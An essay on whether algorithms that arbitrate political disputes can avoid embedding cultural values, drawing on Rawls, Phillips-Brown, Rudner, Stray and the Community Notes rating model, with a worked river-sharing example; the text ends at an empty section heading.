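# Can an algorithm that arbitrates political disputes be free of cultural values?

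## What it means for an algorithm to arbitrate a political dispute

An arbitration algorithm is a fixed procedure that takes in a dispute and returns a settlement, a verdict or a common statement. It may be a one-line formula, a voting rule or a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, usually with further training on people's ratings of its answers). Companies have used such procedures for years. By 2019 eBay was deciding more than 60 million disputes a year, mostly without human intervention, according to a conference address cited in *Can a robojudge be fair?* (Loebl, 2019). Political disputes are harder to arbitrate because the parties often disagree about what counts as a good answer.

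Some argue that an algorithm could settle political disputes without importing anyone's cultural values, because a machine has no side and can apply one rule to everyone. Critics respond that the machine carries the values of the culture that built it, and that the parties often aren't told this.

At a conference, Anyu Lee presented China's plans for resolving disputes online and argued that robot judges that could work in several languages and draw on many court decisions would give correct and consistent rulings in small cross-border cases. Loebl replied some weeks later that fair justice is inseparable from human ethics, and that large corporations and states would control the robots because they hold the data. If a robot judge is unfair simply because it is not human, as Loebl concludes from the first objection, then no improvement in its design would help, and cultural values are irrelevant.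 The second objection does involve values, since whoever trains the system chooses what it learns from.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that developers cannot reach full political neutrality but can approximate it, and that doing so is worthwhile.

### Verdicts, agreements and collective choices

In arbitration, someone outside the dispute hands down a verdict. In mediation, the outsider only helps the parties reach an agreement. Aggregation needs no outsider's opinion, because a rule computes a collective choice from individual ones, as in a referendum. The term "arbitration algorithm" covers systems that do any of these jobs, but a biased system does different harm in each. Any party to a mediation can refuse a proposal they find alien, while the parties to a binding arbitration have to accept the verdict.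 In aggregation, the participants supply the opinions, but the designer's values affect who takes part and how their votes are combined. Loebl thought AI-assisted negotiation was a better future for small claims than an award by a machine.

The kind of disagreement matters as much as the kind of procedure. Whether a voter-identification law lowered turnout is a dispute over facts, which evidence could in principle settle. Two provinces that want water from the same river have a dispute over interests, and a compromise is at least conceivable because both want more of the same thing. Whether state schools may ban religious dress is a dispute over values. The parties disagree about what matters, so a compromise such as enforcing the ban three days a week would satisfy neither side.

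Most political disputes mix questions of fact and value. A dispute over a river, for example, may involve both how much water there is and whether people who have farmed the valley for centuries have a better claim than newcomers. A designer who treats the river as a quantity to divide has already made a decision that one party may reject, because people who hold the river sacred are not asking for a share of it.

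### The parts of an arbitration algorithm

Three kinds of system come up repeatedly in this debate. A division formula computes a split from numbers, such as how much each party values each item and what each would get if talks failed. An opinion-combining procedure turns many people's ballots, ratings or written views into one choice or one text. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements, is an example. A language model used as a judge takes a written account of the dispute and produces a verdict, usually with reasons.

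These algorithms have little in common mechanically, but their designers all name the parties, define the question, choose a standard and decide the form of the verdict.

Invented numbers for the river show how much each stage can change the result. Suppose the river yields 100 units of water a year. The upstream province has 1 million people and has been using 60 units; the downstream province has 3 million people and has been using 40. If the standard is equal shares for each province, each gets 50. If it is equal shares for each person, the upstream province gets 25 and the downstream province gets 75. If it is past use, the split stays at 60 to 40. A computer would apply any of these rules without error, and none of them refers to a particular province.

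The other stages can also change the outcome. If the designer recognises the fishing villages at the river's mouth as a third party, each party's equal share falls to about 33 units. If the dispute is over who owns the river rather than who may draw water this year, an annual quota does not resolve it. Even the wording of the verdict can favour one side. Describing the same 60 units as "historic rights" rather than "past consumption" can suggest a legal entitlement rather than a habit.

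### Neutrality, bias and fairness

An embedded value is a value judgement that shapes a system's output through its data, rules or wording, whether or not anyone intended it. The per-person rule for the river embeds the judgement that people, not provinces, should count equally. A cultural value is a value judgement common in some societies or groups and rejected or ranked lower in others. An embedded value need not be cultural. Presumably few people anywhere would object to preferring settlements that leave both parties better off over settlements that ruin both. A rule that rewards each party in proportion to its contribution is more likely to embed a cultural value. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites psychological research in which people from individualist cultures tended to favour proportional reward, while people from collectivist cultures put more weight on equality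 and need, especially within their own group.

A system is neutral when nothing outside its aim influences its results. This definition follows Phillips-Brown (2024), who gives the example in *Algorithmic neutrality* of a government agency that must distribute vaccines so as to save the most lives. If the agency withholds doses from provinces that a rival party governs, it is not neutral, because a political value has influenced a distribution meant to save lives. Values that are not part of the aim are external values, and a system is biased, in this sense, when an external value influences its results. Phillips-Brown also argues that most aims leave gaps that only external values can fill.

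Nobody can therefore judge a system neutral without naming the aim, and a system may have several. Phillips-Brown distinguishes the *stated* aim, what the operator says the system is doing, from the *intended* aim, what the operator means it to do. If a government announces an algorithm for finding compromises and secretly builds it to protect the governing party, the system is badly biased relative to the stated aim but might be perfectly neutral relative to the intended one.

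Fairness, which means giving each party the treatment it is owed, is a moral notion, whereas neutrality and bias describe how a system works. Neutral conduct can be unfair. In a case that the philosopher Joseph Raz discussed and Reis (2025) retells in *Liberalismo político*, a father declines to intervene in a quarrel between his two children, and the stronger child wins. The father took no side, but the weaker child may still have a complaint. Departures from neutrality can also be defensible. An admissions system that aims to rank applicants by ability is biased if social justice considerations override ability, but Phillips-Brown points out that someone who values social justice more than ability would welcome that bias.

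Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality more narrowly, as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They add that what looks neutral from one cultural perspective may look biased from another. Some of that disagreement disappears once the observers say which aim they have in mind, but some will remain because people can also disagree about which aim an arbitrator ought to have.

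### Rawls's three senses of neutrality

Political philosophers worked on a similar problem before there were language models. They asked whether a modern state can be neutral between citizens who hold rival "comprehensive doctrines", meaning whole outlooks, religious or otherwise, on what is good in life. The American philosopher John Rawls took up the question in his 1988 essay *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* and again in his 1993 book *Political Liberalism*. He wrote the essay partly to answer the charge that a liberal conception of justice is arbitrarily biased in favour of individualism, and in it he distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect.

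Under neutrality of procedure, as Rudisill explains in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, a procedure is neutral if its justification appeals to no values at all, or only to values that everyone affected shares. Commentators disagree about whether Rawls thought his own theory qualified. Rudisill, working from the essay, says he did. Klosko, in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, and Reis, both working from the book, say he did not. They seem to be right, since on Reis's account Rawls held that his principles of justice are substantive and go well beyond procedural values.

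Neutrality of aim means that the state does not design its institutions or policies to favour any comprehensive doctrine. Rawls accepted neutrality in this sense but rejected a broader version, in which the state guarantees everyone an equal opportunity to pursue any conception of the good. He rejected it because some conceptions are incompatible with justice, such as Rudisill's example of one that values violence for its own sake. Reis reports that Rawls's theory can meet the guarantee if it covers only permissible conceptions.

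Neutrality of effect would require the state to avoid making people more likely to adopt one doctrine than another, or to compensate when it does. Rawls abandoned this goal, arguing that the basic institutions of any just constitutional state inevitably influence which doctrines last and gain followers, and that trying to cancel that influence is futile. Dai and Xiao mention schools, which bias the social climate whatever their teachers intend. Most defenders of state neutrality have followed Rawls, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* cite an argument by Wall that they dismiss neutrality of effect too quickly.

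How far Rawls's reason for abandoning neutrality of effect applies to an algorithm depends on the dispute. His reason concerns how a whole society's institutions affect ways of life over generations. It does not show that equal effects are impossible when two parties are dividing a sum of money. An observer can at least count what each side gains, provided that somebody has settled the baseline to count from. A ruling on religious dress in schools is much closer to the case Rawls had in mind, because either answer will make some ways of life easier to keep up than others.

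Neutrality of aim may be too easy to satisfy. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten imagines legislators who establish an official church without believing its teachings, only because they expect the link with the majority's religion to strengthen the state's authority. The policy plainly favors one religion, even though their intentions are neutral between religions. Patten therefore adds neutrality of treatment, which requires the policy itself, whatever its intentions or effects, to help or hinder rival conceptions of the good equally.

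The addition is useful for algorithms. For example, a land-dispute system might accept written deeds as evidence but have no way of entering oral testimony. This puts a community that keeps its history orally at a disadvantage, even if the system's designers meant no harm, and anyone can find this out by reading the rules. Intentions are harder to inspect. Fisher and colleagues note that outsiders can never fully discern a decision-maker's true intent, and that the consequences of a decision are uncertain too.

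### Three questions that people run together

"Can the algorithm be free of values?" may mean whether it can be free of all values, free of one culture's values, or acceptable to every side.

Nothing that issues verdicts can be free of all values, because applying a standard means ranking some outcomes above others, which is a value judgement. Sandel (1994) made a related point in *Political Liberalism*, a review of Rawls's book, by asking how anyone could oppose slavery without presupposing some moral view. Fisher and colleagues observe that even a policy of neutrality affirms tolerance and civility.

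Showing that an arbitration algorithm rests on a value does not by itself show that its verdicts favour either party. Patten points out that people are often neutral for reasons that are not themselves neutral. The United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. Its reason is partisan, but it may still treat Denmark and Norway even-handedly.

Whether a system can be free of the values of *one culture* is less settled. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued, in Reis's summary, that liberalism began as a neutral framework above every tradition and became another tradition, with its own founding texts, norms and loyalties. Reis replies that MacIntyre is right about effects but wrong about justification, because a state can still give reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept.

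That reply works only for people who already share many ideas. Rawls (1985) says in *Justice As Fairness* that his conception of justice starts from within a particular political tradition. Klosko objects that Rawls never offers evidence that even citizens of liberal societies agree on the ideas he starts from. Rudisill tests the theory on a strict Calvinist who holds that all human good lies in obedience to God, and finds that it is not neutral towards that person in any sense. If Rudisill is right, Rawls's argument does not defend liberal justice outside the culture of modern Western countries. An algorithm that arbitrates between two parties in such a country might borrow Rawls's kind of neutrality, but it would need a further argument to arbitrate between parties from different political traditions.

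A ruling is acceptable to every side if all the parties accept it or, in the version Rawls preferred, if they would accept it were they reasonable. Under either version, acceptability and freedom from cultural values do not always go together. Two villages of the same faith may both welcome a ruling under their own religious law, although it rests entirely on one culture's values. The upstream province in the river case may fully believe that people count equally and still refuse to sign when it learns that its share is 25.

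## Why a stated aim leaves room for outside values

Even if both provinces in the river case sincerely asked an algorithm to settle their dispute fairly, their request would not specify how many units of water each should get. Phillips-Brown finds this kind of gap in most aims. Something outside the aim has to fill it, so a system with such an aim cannot be neutral.

### Aims with several dimensions

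Phillips-Brown's main example is a search engine, whose aim is to return relevant results. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form, and also covers forest fires and the unremarkable Hurricane Hortense. A shorter page covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The long page is more informative, but the short one covers a better-known storm and a type of disaster that more closely resembles a hurricane.

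Informativeness, salience and similarity are separate dimensions of relevance. Judging which page is more relevant overall requires knowing how much each dimension counts, and Phillips-Brown holds that no weighting is privileged. The idea of relevance doesn't determine, for example, whether informativeness counts twice as much as salience or half as much. The two pages are therefore incomparable rather than tied. If they were tied, adding one useful sentence to either page would make it more relevant than the other, and it seems odd that one sentence could settle the matter. The search engine still has to rank one page above the other, and relevance alone cannot determine the order.

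Fairness seems to have the same structure. In the river case, one consideration is past use, which gives the upstream province 60 of the 100 units, and another is equal shares per person, which gives it 25. Suppose the designer takes a weighted average, with a weight of *w* on past use and 1 − *w* on equal shares. The upstream province then gets 60*w* + 25(1 − *w*), or 25 + 35*w*, units. Each value of *w* between 0 and 1 produces a different settlement, and the instruction to be fair does not specify which value to use.

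An aim can also be incomplete because it is vague or because its parts conflict. Phillips-Brown imagines an algorithm that sorts children in foster care by their risk of abuse if they return to their families. The aim of identifying children at high risk does not determine whether "high" begins at 10%, 20% or 50%. Another imagined algorithm gives each defendant awaiting trial a single score for two risks, committing a crime and failing to appear in court. If one defendant is slightly more likely to commit a crime and another is slightly more likely to miss the hearing, the aim does not determine who should get the higher score. An arbitration algorithm that had to find settlements both fair and durable would often face a similar conflict, because a settlement that the stronger party will not break may give that party more than its fair share.

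Phillips-Brown accepts that the user's purpose sometimes supplies the missing weights. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. The two men would want different pages from the same search, and knowing which of them was asking could be enough to rank the results. But a child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no purpose precise enough to determine a ranking.

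The reply is even weaker in arbitration, because there are at least two users and their purposes conflict. It works only if the users agree on the weights in advance. If the provinces had signed a treaty setting *w* at 0.3, the algorithm would give the upstream province 35.5 units and the designer would not have to choose *w*. The treaty would still contain a value judgement, but the parties would have made it themselves.

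### Choosing at random

Phillips-Brown responds to the suggestion that the algorithm might avoid taking sides by choosing its weights at random. The response uses the example of a newspaper that has room for one interview before a presidential election. Two Democrats and four Republicans are running, and the newspaper commits to choosing by lot.

Suppose a newspaper will interview one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If each candidate has a 1/6 chance, the chance that a Democrat gets the interview is 1/3 and the chance that a Republican gets it is 2/3. The newspaper could instead toss a coin between the parties and then draw a name from the winning party. Each party would then have a 1/2 chance, but each Democrat would have a 1/4 chance and each Republican only 1/8. The newspaper can't be neutral between candidates and between parties at the same time, because equal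 chances for individuals give the larger party a greater total chance. This conflict would disappear if each party had three candidates, but it could return if the six were grouped by sex or race.

Drawing lots among standards of fairness raises the same difficulty. If the draw is between past use and equal shares for each person, the upstream province would receive 42.5 units on average. If the designer adds a third standard, equal shares for each province, which would give the upstream province 50 units, its average rises to 45. The designer therefore influences the result by choosing which standards go into the draw.

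A lottery can still be useful because, once the parties have accepted the list of options, no official can steer a particular case. The parties may well prefer that to an official's discretion, but they need some other way to decide which options belong on the list.

### Complementing an aim and overriding it

An external value *overrides* an aim when it makes the system prefer a result that is worse by the aim's own standard. The European Union fined Google €2.42 billion after finding that its search engine unfairly favoured the company's own shopping service. The allegation was that Google ranked its own pages above more relevant ones for financial gain. An external value *complements* an aim when the aim does not rank two options and the value decides between them. (Phillips-Brown's latest version uses the word "supplement" for this.)

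In the river example, suppose past use and equal shares for each person are the only considerations that bear on fairness. Giving the upstream province 70 units is then less fair than giving it 60, because 70 is further from both its past use and its share by population. If an algorithm returned 70, something must have overridden fairness, such as a wish to please the province with the larger army. But any figure from 25 to 60 follows from some choice of *w*, so a value that leads to 30 rather than 50 only complements the aim.

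Where this line falls depends on which considerations count. If contribution counts and the upstream province built the dams, 70 units may no longer be worse than 60 on every consideration. A party that accuses the algorithm of overriding fairness therefore has to say what it thinks fairness includes.

Outside values have to fill the gaps in an incomplete aim, but they never have to override it. The upstream province could reasonably complain about which outside value helped to set *w*, but it would be pointless to complain that an outside value was used at all.

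Phillips-Brown gives an example that helps separate good complaints from bad ones. A search engine's operator has no political motives but gives salience a lot of weight. Pages about a little-known party rank low because few people have heard of it, and the low ranking keeps it little known. The party has grounds for complaint because the operator could just as well have given salience less weight. A party whose pages were less relevant under every possible weighting would have no such grounds. By the same reasoning, the upstream province can object to getting 25 units when other weightings would give it more, but not to being refused 70.

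The operator in this example could truthfully say that political values played no part in the rankings. Phillips-Brown calls this *local* neutrality, meaning freedom from one kind of outside value, as opposed to *global* neutrality, which is freedom from all of them. Local neutrality is possible, and it is a good answer to the charge that the operator was trying to help a party, but it does not answer the little-known party's complaint about the weighting.

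### When an algorithm "secretly" encodes values

Critics often accuse algorithms of secretly encoding values. This charge can describe two different situations, and distinguishing a system's stated aim from its intended aim helps to separate them.

An algorithm's stated aim can differ from its actual one, as when a government announces an algorithm for finding compromises but secretly builds it to protect the governing party. This is deception, and a political value overrides the stated aim. A critic could support the charge with internal documents, or with a pattern of settlements that always favor the same side and are worse than the alternatives on every dimension of fairness.

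In the other case, the government sincerely wants fair settlements, and an engineer sets *w* at 0.5 without telling anyone or giving it much thought. The stated and intended aims are the same, and both are incomplete. A value judgement has shaped every settlement without the parties' knowledge, but nobody has lied to them. Publishing the weight would end the secrecy, but it wouldn't expose a fraud, as publishing the partisan algorithm's workings would.

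An operator might try to avoid a charge of bias by stating a different aim. A government could announce that its algorithm settles disputes in favour of the ruling party, and the algorithm would be neutral relative to both its stated and its intended aim. Phillips-Brown's latest version blocks this move by appealing to a *conceptual* aim, which a thing has because of the kind of thing it is. A photocopier that is built not to copy banknotes is still a photocopier, and its conceptual aim is still to copy. Search engines belong to companies that want profits, but the philosopher Jessie Munton argues that making a profit is not part of a search engine's task as such.

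The idea is harder to apply to arbitration than to photocopying. An algorithm that openly served one party would presumably not count as an arbitrator. But people who agree on that may disagree about whether an arbitrator's task is to apply existing law, to keep the peace or to give each side what it deserves, and these aims can require different verdicts.

### Rudner's argument about accepting hypotheses

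Phillips-Brown modelled the argument on one about science from Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Others had already argued that values enter science because scientists choose which problems to study, or because scientists are human and have preferences. Rudner found these arguments weak, since a defender of value-free science could answer that scientists choose a problem before the science begins, and that good scientists keep their preferences out of their work.

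Rudner's own argument is about accepting or rejecting hypotheses, which scientists do as scientists. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how morally bad a mistake would be. People would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The evidence may support 95% confidence, but, as Phillips-Brown notes in a 2023 draft, it gives no reason to accept the hypothesis at 95% rather than hold out for 99%.

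The same problem arises in the factual part of a political dispute. Suppose an algorithm rules on a voter-identification law and estimates a probability *p* that the law lowered turnout. Let *a* be the loss from striking down a harmless law and *b* the loss from keeping a harmful one. Striking the law down has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If striking down a harmless law is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. The same estimate of 80% can therefore lead to opposite verdicts, depending on how the designer weighs the two mistakes.

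Some of Rudner's opponents replied that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave it to others to act. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. His answer is not entirely convincing, since people can offer an estimate without treating it as settled. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, says that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. The opponents' reply is less applicable to an arbitration algorithm than to a scientist, because only reporting a probability of 80% would not settle the dispute.

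### The extension to machine learning

Machine learning programs find patterns in past data and apply them to new cases, so they also have to go beyond their evidence. Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that even a superhuman engineer, immune to commercial pressure and self-interest, could not build such a program without relying on values. Any finite set of data fits many different generalisations, and the program needs further assumptions to choose among them.

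Defenders of value-free science accept that researchers need assumptions of this kind, provided they serve only the search for truth. Simplicity is a standard example, but Johnson draws on the philosopher Helen Longino to argue that even simplicity can bring in social values. US regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, because the clinical trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that many women who took it at night still had enough in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Assuming one kind of patient was simpler, and that patient was male because society treated men as the standard case.

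Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, starts from the "No Free Lunch" theorem in mathematics. Roughly, without any assumptions about the problem, no learning method can be expected to do better than another on new cases. Suppose a program is given the rulings in ten land disputes and has to predict the eleventh. For every imaginable world in which the eleventh ruling favours the farmer, there is another with the same first ten rulings in which it favours the landlord. Dotan concludes that accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one theory over another, and that the natural way to choose is by values unrelated to truth.

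Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks Johnson and Dotan are too quick to conclude that a program involves values because it needs assumptions. The version of the theorem that Dotan uses treats all possible situations as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned from experience. Weaker versions still show that a program needs some assumptions, but engineers can choose those assumptions because they believe they are true. In 1989, for example, Yann LeCun and colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. To make it accurate, they designed it around what they knew about images, such as that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere.

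Sterkenburg nonetheless agrees that accuracy cannot settle every choice. LeCun's team could not train the network by counting its mistakes, because their training method needed a measure of error that changes smoothly, so they used one that does. Sterkenburg leaves open whether to call such practical decisions value judgements. He also admits that social values are easier to find elsewhere in the process, for example in deciding what problem to solve, and that engineers cannot neatly separate those decisions from the design of the learning step.

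His defence of machine learning applies to an arbitration algorithm only on questions of fact. Designers can check a program that reads postcodes against the digits the writer meant, and a program that predicts court rulings against the actual rulings. But if the program's task is to say how the courts *should* rule, its designers cannot check its output against the facts in the same way, and they cannot work out from their beliefs about the river or the voters how much past use should count.

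### Splitting the difference and staying out

Fisher and colleagues argue that an arbitrator is not neutral when it splits the difference between the parties or declines to rule, even though both policies might seem to avoid the problem of weights. Their argument draws in part on Iwasa (2010).

They point out that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are political positions too. In the river case, the midpoint between 25 and 60 units is 42.5, but a province that believes every person should count equally has no reason to regard that as neutral. The midpoint also depends on what each side asks for. If the upstream province raised its claim from 60 units to 90, the midpoint would rise to 57.5, so the policy rewards exaggeration.

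A midpoint does not necessarily favour one of the parties. A moderate verdict on taxes takes a position, but it may favour the left no more than the right. It does favour moderates, but that matters much less if they are not a party to the dispute. Fisher and colleagues are right that splitting the difference requires a value judgement, but an arbitrator that aims only to avoid favouring either of two named parties might sometimes succeed that way.

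Declining to rule tends to favour the stronger side, as in Raz's story of the father who stays out of his children's quarrel. Fisher and colleagues cite work on international conflicts in which a neutral stance often benefited the stronger nation. If an arbitrator declines to rule on the river, the upstream province can go on taking its 60 units, because the water reaches it first. Whether this counts as bias depends on the arbitrator's aim. Declining is neutral if the arbitrator aims only to add nothing to either side's strength, but not if it aims at a fair division, because declining leaves the division to geography and power.

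Fisher and colleagues also mention a problem specific to language models. Their output is partly random, so a model that was neutral on average could still favour one side in a particular answer. This matters more in arbitration than in most other uses because the parties usually get only one verdict.

### How much the argument proves

Phillips-Brown assumes that some options are incomparable. Many philosophers accept this, but Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) argue that of any two things, one is at least as skilled, as relevant or as fair as the other. If they are right, either one of any two settlements is fairer or they are equally fair, and the aim of fairness may leave no gap for outside values to fill.

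Even if there is a fact about the correct weights, a designer who doesn't know it would have to guess. The designer would then face Rudner's question of how bad an error favouring one province would be compared with an error favouring the other. Outside values would still enter, but because of the designer's ignorance, not because fairness itself is incomplete. It is therefore safer to conclude that real arbitration algorithms depend on outside values than that perfect neutrality is impossible in principle.

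Phillips-Brown also needs only some options to be incomparable, and grants that LeBron James is a better basketball player than Phillips-Brown. Some disputes are just as easy to settle. If repairing a leaking canal would give both provinces more water without making anyone worse off, a settlement that includes the repair is better on every dimension than one that doesn't, so choosing between them requires no outside value.

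A gap may also be filled without anyone making a value judgement. An engineer might leave *w* at 0.5 only because that was the software's default, and Sterkenburg notes that people do not necessarily fall back on values when truth-related reasons run out. But the setting still embeds a value judgement, because it makes past use and population count equally in every settlement.

Whether the value is *cultural* depends on whether people in different societies would choose different weights. This is an empirical question, so the argument about incomplete aims can't settle it.

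A designer can also make the value explicit by publishing *w*, explaining the choice and showing what each province would get under other weights. Rudner recommended something similar for science. He thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgements they made and those they might have made instead, and that making such judgements unconsciously left part of the scientific method out of control.

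An outside value is not necessarily objectionable. A search engine that refuses to return child sexual abuse material overrides relevance for people who search for it, and Phillips-Brown thinks it is right to do so. Some searches for "suicide" return both pages that describe methods and pages that try to dissuade the reader, with neither kind more relevant overall. An operator who puts the dissuading pages first uses the value of preserving life to complement relevance. Any other order would also depend on something besides relevance, so someone who objects to that ranking has to explain what is wrong with using that value there.

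## Deciding who counts as a side

The weight *w* in the river case divides the water between two provinces. If the fishing villages at the river's mouth have no standing in the dispute, they get nothing, whatever the value of *w*. An arbiter must therefore decide who the parties are, and which positions are too marginal to hear, before it can weigh anyone's claims.

### Numbers, stakes and the cutoff

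Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes that an AI system should answer controversial questions so that as many people as possible on each side say the answer fairly includes their view, with equal approval from each side. This test requires a list of sides. Stray counts each group with a major position in the debate as a side, so the list changes with the issue. A plan for a new airport, for example, can divide neighbours who vote for the same party. As a conflict escalates, though, people tend to sort themselves into two large camps.

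Only "significant" positions get a place on the list. Stray means positions that many people hold or, perhaps, positions that are consequential for many people. These two criteria can give different results. Suppose the fishing villages have 20,000 inhabitants, about half a percent of everyone who depends on the river. A cutoff at 1% of the population leaves them out. A cutoff based on stakes might put them first, because a dry river mouth would end their livelihood. Counting people is easier than measuring stakes, but it builds in the judgement that a large group's mild preference deserves a hearing before a small group's survival. Measuring stakes means judging how bad each loss would be, and people who hold the river sacred will judge that differently from people who irrigate with it.

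Stray's test treats all the groups on the list equally, whatever their size. That protects minorities, but it also gives groups a reason to fight over the cutoff, because crossing it takes a group from having no say to having as much say as the majority. Stray warns that an adversary could make a position look more popular than it is, for instance by poisoning the data that the system learns from. A party could also gain by splitting. If every party gets an equal share, the two provinces get 50 units each. But if the downstream province persuades the arbiter to treat it as three districts, each of the four parties gets 25 units, so the downstream districts get 75 in total.

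The list also has to be short. Stray thinks an evaluator may be limited to as few as three to five groups. That may be enough in a country with two dominant parties. In a country with a dozen religious and linguistic communities, the evaluator would have to merge some of them, and those communities might not agree that they are one side.

### Fringe views and false balance

Wikipedia's editors face the same cutoff when they decide which views an article should cover. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of the encyclopedia, wrote in a 2002 draft of its neutrality policy that articles should fairly represent all sides of a dispute. The current policy asks for all the *significant* views that reliable sources have published, and Sanger objects to the change.

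Wikipedia's cutoff thus depends on sources, while Stray's depends on people. Under Wikipedia's guideline on fringe theories, which CAPipedia's *Fringe theories* reproduces, an idea that lacks broad support among scholars in its field may have its own article but must not take up undue space in an article about a mainstream idea. A belief can therefore be fringe even if a third of the public holds it. Wikipedia's *What FRINGE is not*, an essay by contributors, explains, however, that a minor political opinion cannot be fringe, because scholarship does not settle political questions, and that the separate rule on undue weight applies instead.

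This division is sensible, but an arbiter who copied it would have to decide which sources are reliable. A community that keeps its history orally publishes very little, so a test based on published views could exclude it from a land dispute, just as a system that accepts only written deeds could.

The argument for some such cutoff is that the arbiter creates a false balance without one. Wikipedia's *Neutrality does not mean relativism* quotes a policy passage that warns against presenting conspiracy theories or pseudoscience beside accepted scholarship as if they were equally valid. Stray gives every side equal footing, which seems to invite this.

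Stray replies that equal treatment is owed to the people who hold the opinions and does not imply that the opinions are equally good. Equal treatment also has a practical basis, because a faction with repugnant views does not disappear when others shut it out of normal politics, and excluding it risks a collapse into a contest of brute power. This does not commit Stray to hedging every fact. An AI system usually need not mention the flat-earth theory when someone asks about the shape of the earth. It should give the theory's best arguments to a user who believes it, in the hope that the user will find the arguments for a round earth more convincing. Perhaps it should also do so if a consequential policy debate depended on the question.

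Respect for people seems to require giving them a hearing, but it is doubtful that it requires more. A court can listen to everything a party has to say and still rule against it without disrespect. Stray's survey question fits this well, because it asks people whether an answer includes their view fairly, and they can say yes even if they think the answer is wrong. The problem arises when a system needs every side's agreement before it can reach a verdict on a matter of fact, because any side can then veto the verdict.

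### How Community Notes finds the sides

An algorithm can look for the sides in data, so nobody has to list them. Stray mentions Pol.is, an online deliberation platform that clusters participants' opinions. The most widely studied example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X promises to show a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) report in *The trust-consensus paradox* that in January 2025 Meta announced it would replace its third-party fact-checkers with a system that uses the same open-source algorithm.

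X does not ask contributors for their politics. It works out who disagrees with whom from their past ratings, which it records as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The basic model predicts each rating as follows:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The overall mean is the general level of ratings across the system. Leniency is how generous or harsh a rater tends to be. Helpfulness is how well a note does with raters regardless of their viewpoint. The rater's and the note's positions are points on a number line, and their product is positive when they are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.

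Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, the rater's leniency is 0.1 and the note's helpfulness is 0.1. If the rater's position is 0.6 and the note's is 0.5, their product is 0.3 and the predicted rating is 1. For an equally lenient rater at −0.6, the product is −0.3 and the predicted rating is 0.4. In the model, the difference between the two predictions comes entirely from the raters' positions.

The software fits the model by choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty that grows as each leniency, helpfulness or position value moves away from zero (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026, *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*). The penalties stop the model from drawing strong conclusions from a few ratings. They also keep new raters near zero, so the system treats a newcomer as politically neutral until there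 are enough ratings to indicate otherwise. Which side gets positive values is arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every position value leaves their products unchanged.

A note's helpfulness is roughly the average of what remains of its ratings after the software subtracts the overall mean, each rater's leniency and the product of the positions. If only one side likes a note, the positions account for most of its support and little remains. The penalties reinforce this effect. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model with settings that match X's code, in which the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on positions, so attributing one-sided support to position incurs a smaller penalty than attributing it to helpfulness.

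The basic model classes a note as helpful, and therefore fit to show, if its helpfulness term is at least 0.40, and as not helpful if the term is −0.08 or lower (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). The deployed system has since gained more models and checks. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, one of them requires the note's own position to be between −0.5 and 0.5.

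### What changes when sides count equally

Before March 2022 the system used something closer to a vote, counting a note as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said it was. To see what the change does, suppose one side makes up 80% of the raters and the other 20%. Note A is approved by 90% of the larger side and 20% of the smaller, while note B is approved by 60% of both. Among all raters, A has 76% approval (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20) and B has 60%, so A would win a vote, but a rule that rewards agreement across sides would rank B higher.

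If the two sides are equally far from zero, say at +1 and −1, the formula gives B the win, whatever the sizes of the two sides. Without leniency and the penalties, the formula predicts a rating of *h* + *p* from one side and *h* − *p* from the other, where *h* is the overall mean plus the note's helpfulness and *p* is the note's position. For note A, these must equal 0.9 and 0.2, so *h* is 0.55 and *p* is 0.35. For note B, *h* is 0.6 and *p* is 0, so B has the higher helpfulness.

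The sizes of the two sides affect the result again if zero lies somewhere else. If the larger side is at +0.25 and the smaller at −1, the same steps give note A an *h* of 0.76, exactly its share of the overall vote, and A wins again. The ratings can't determine which placement is right, because moving every rater along the line by the same amount, and adjusting each note's helpfulness to match, leaves every prediction unchanged. Only the penalties determine where zero goes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, accordingly describe the strength of the penalties as one of the ways X decides how much divisive material will stay unresolved.

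### One main line of division

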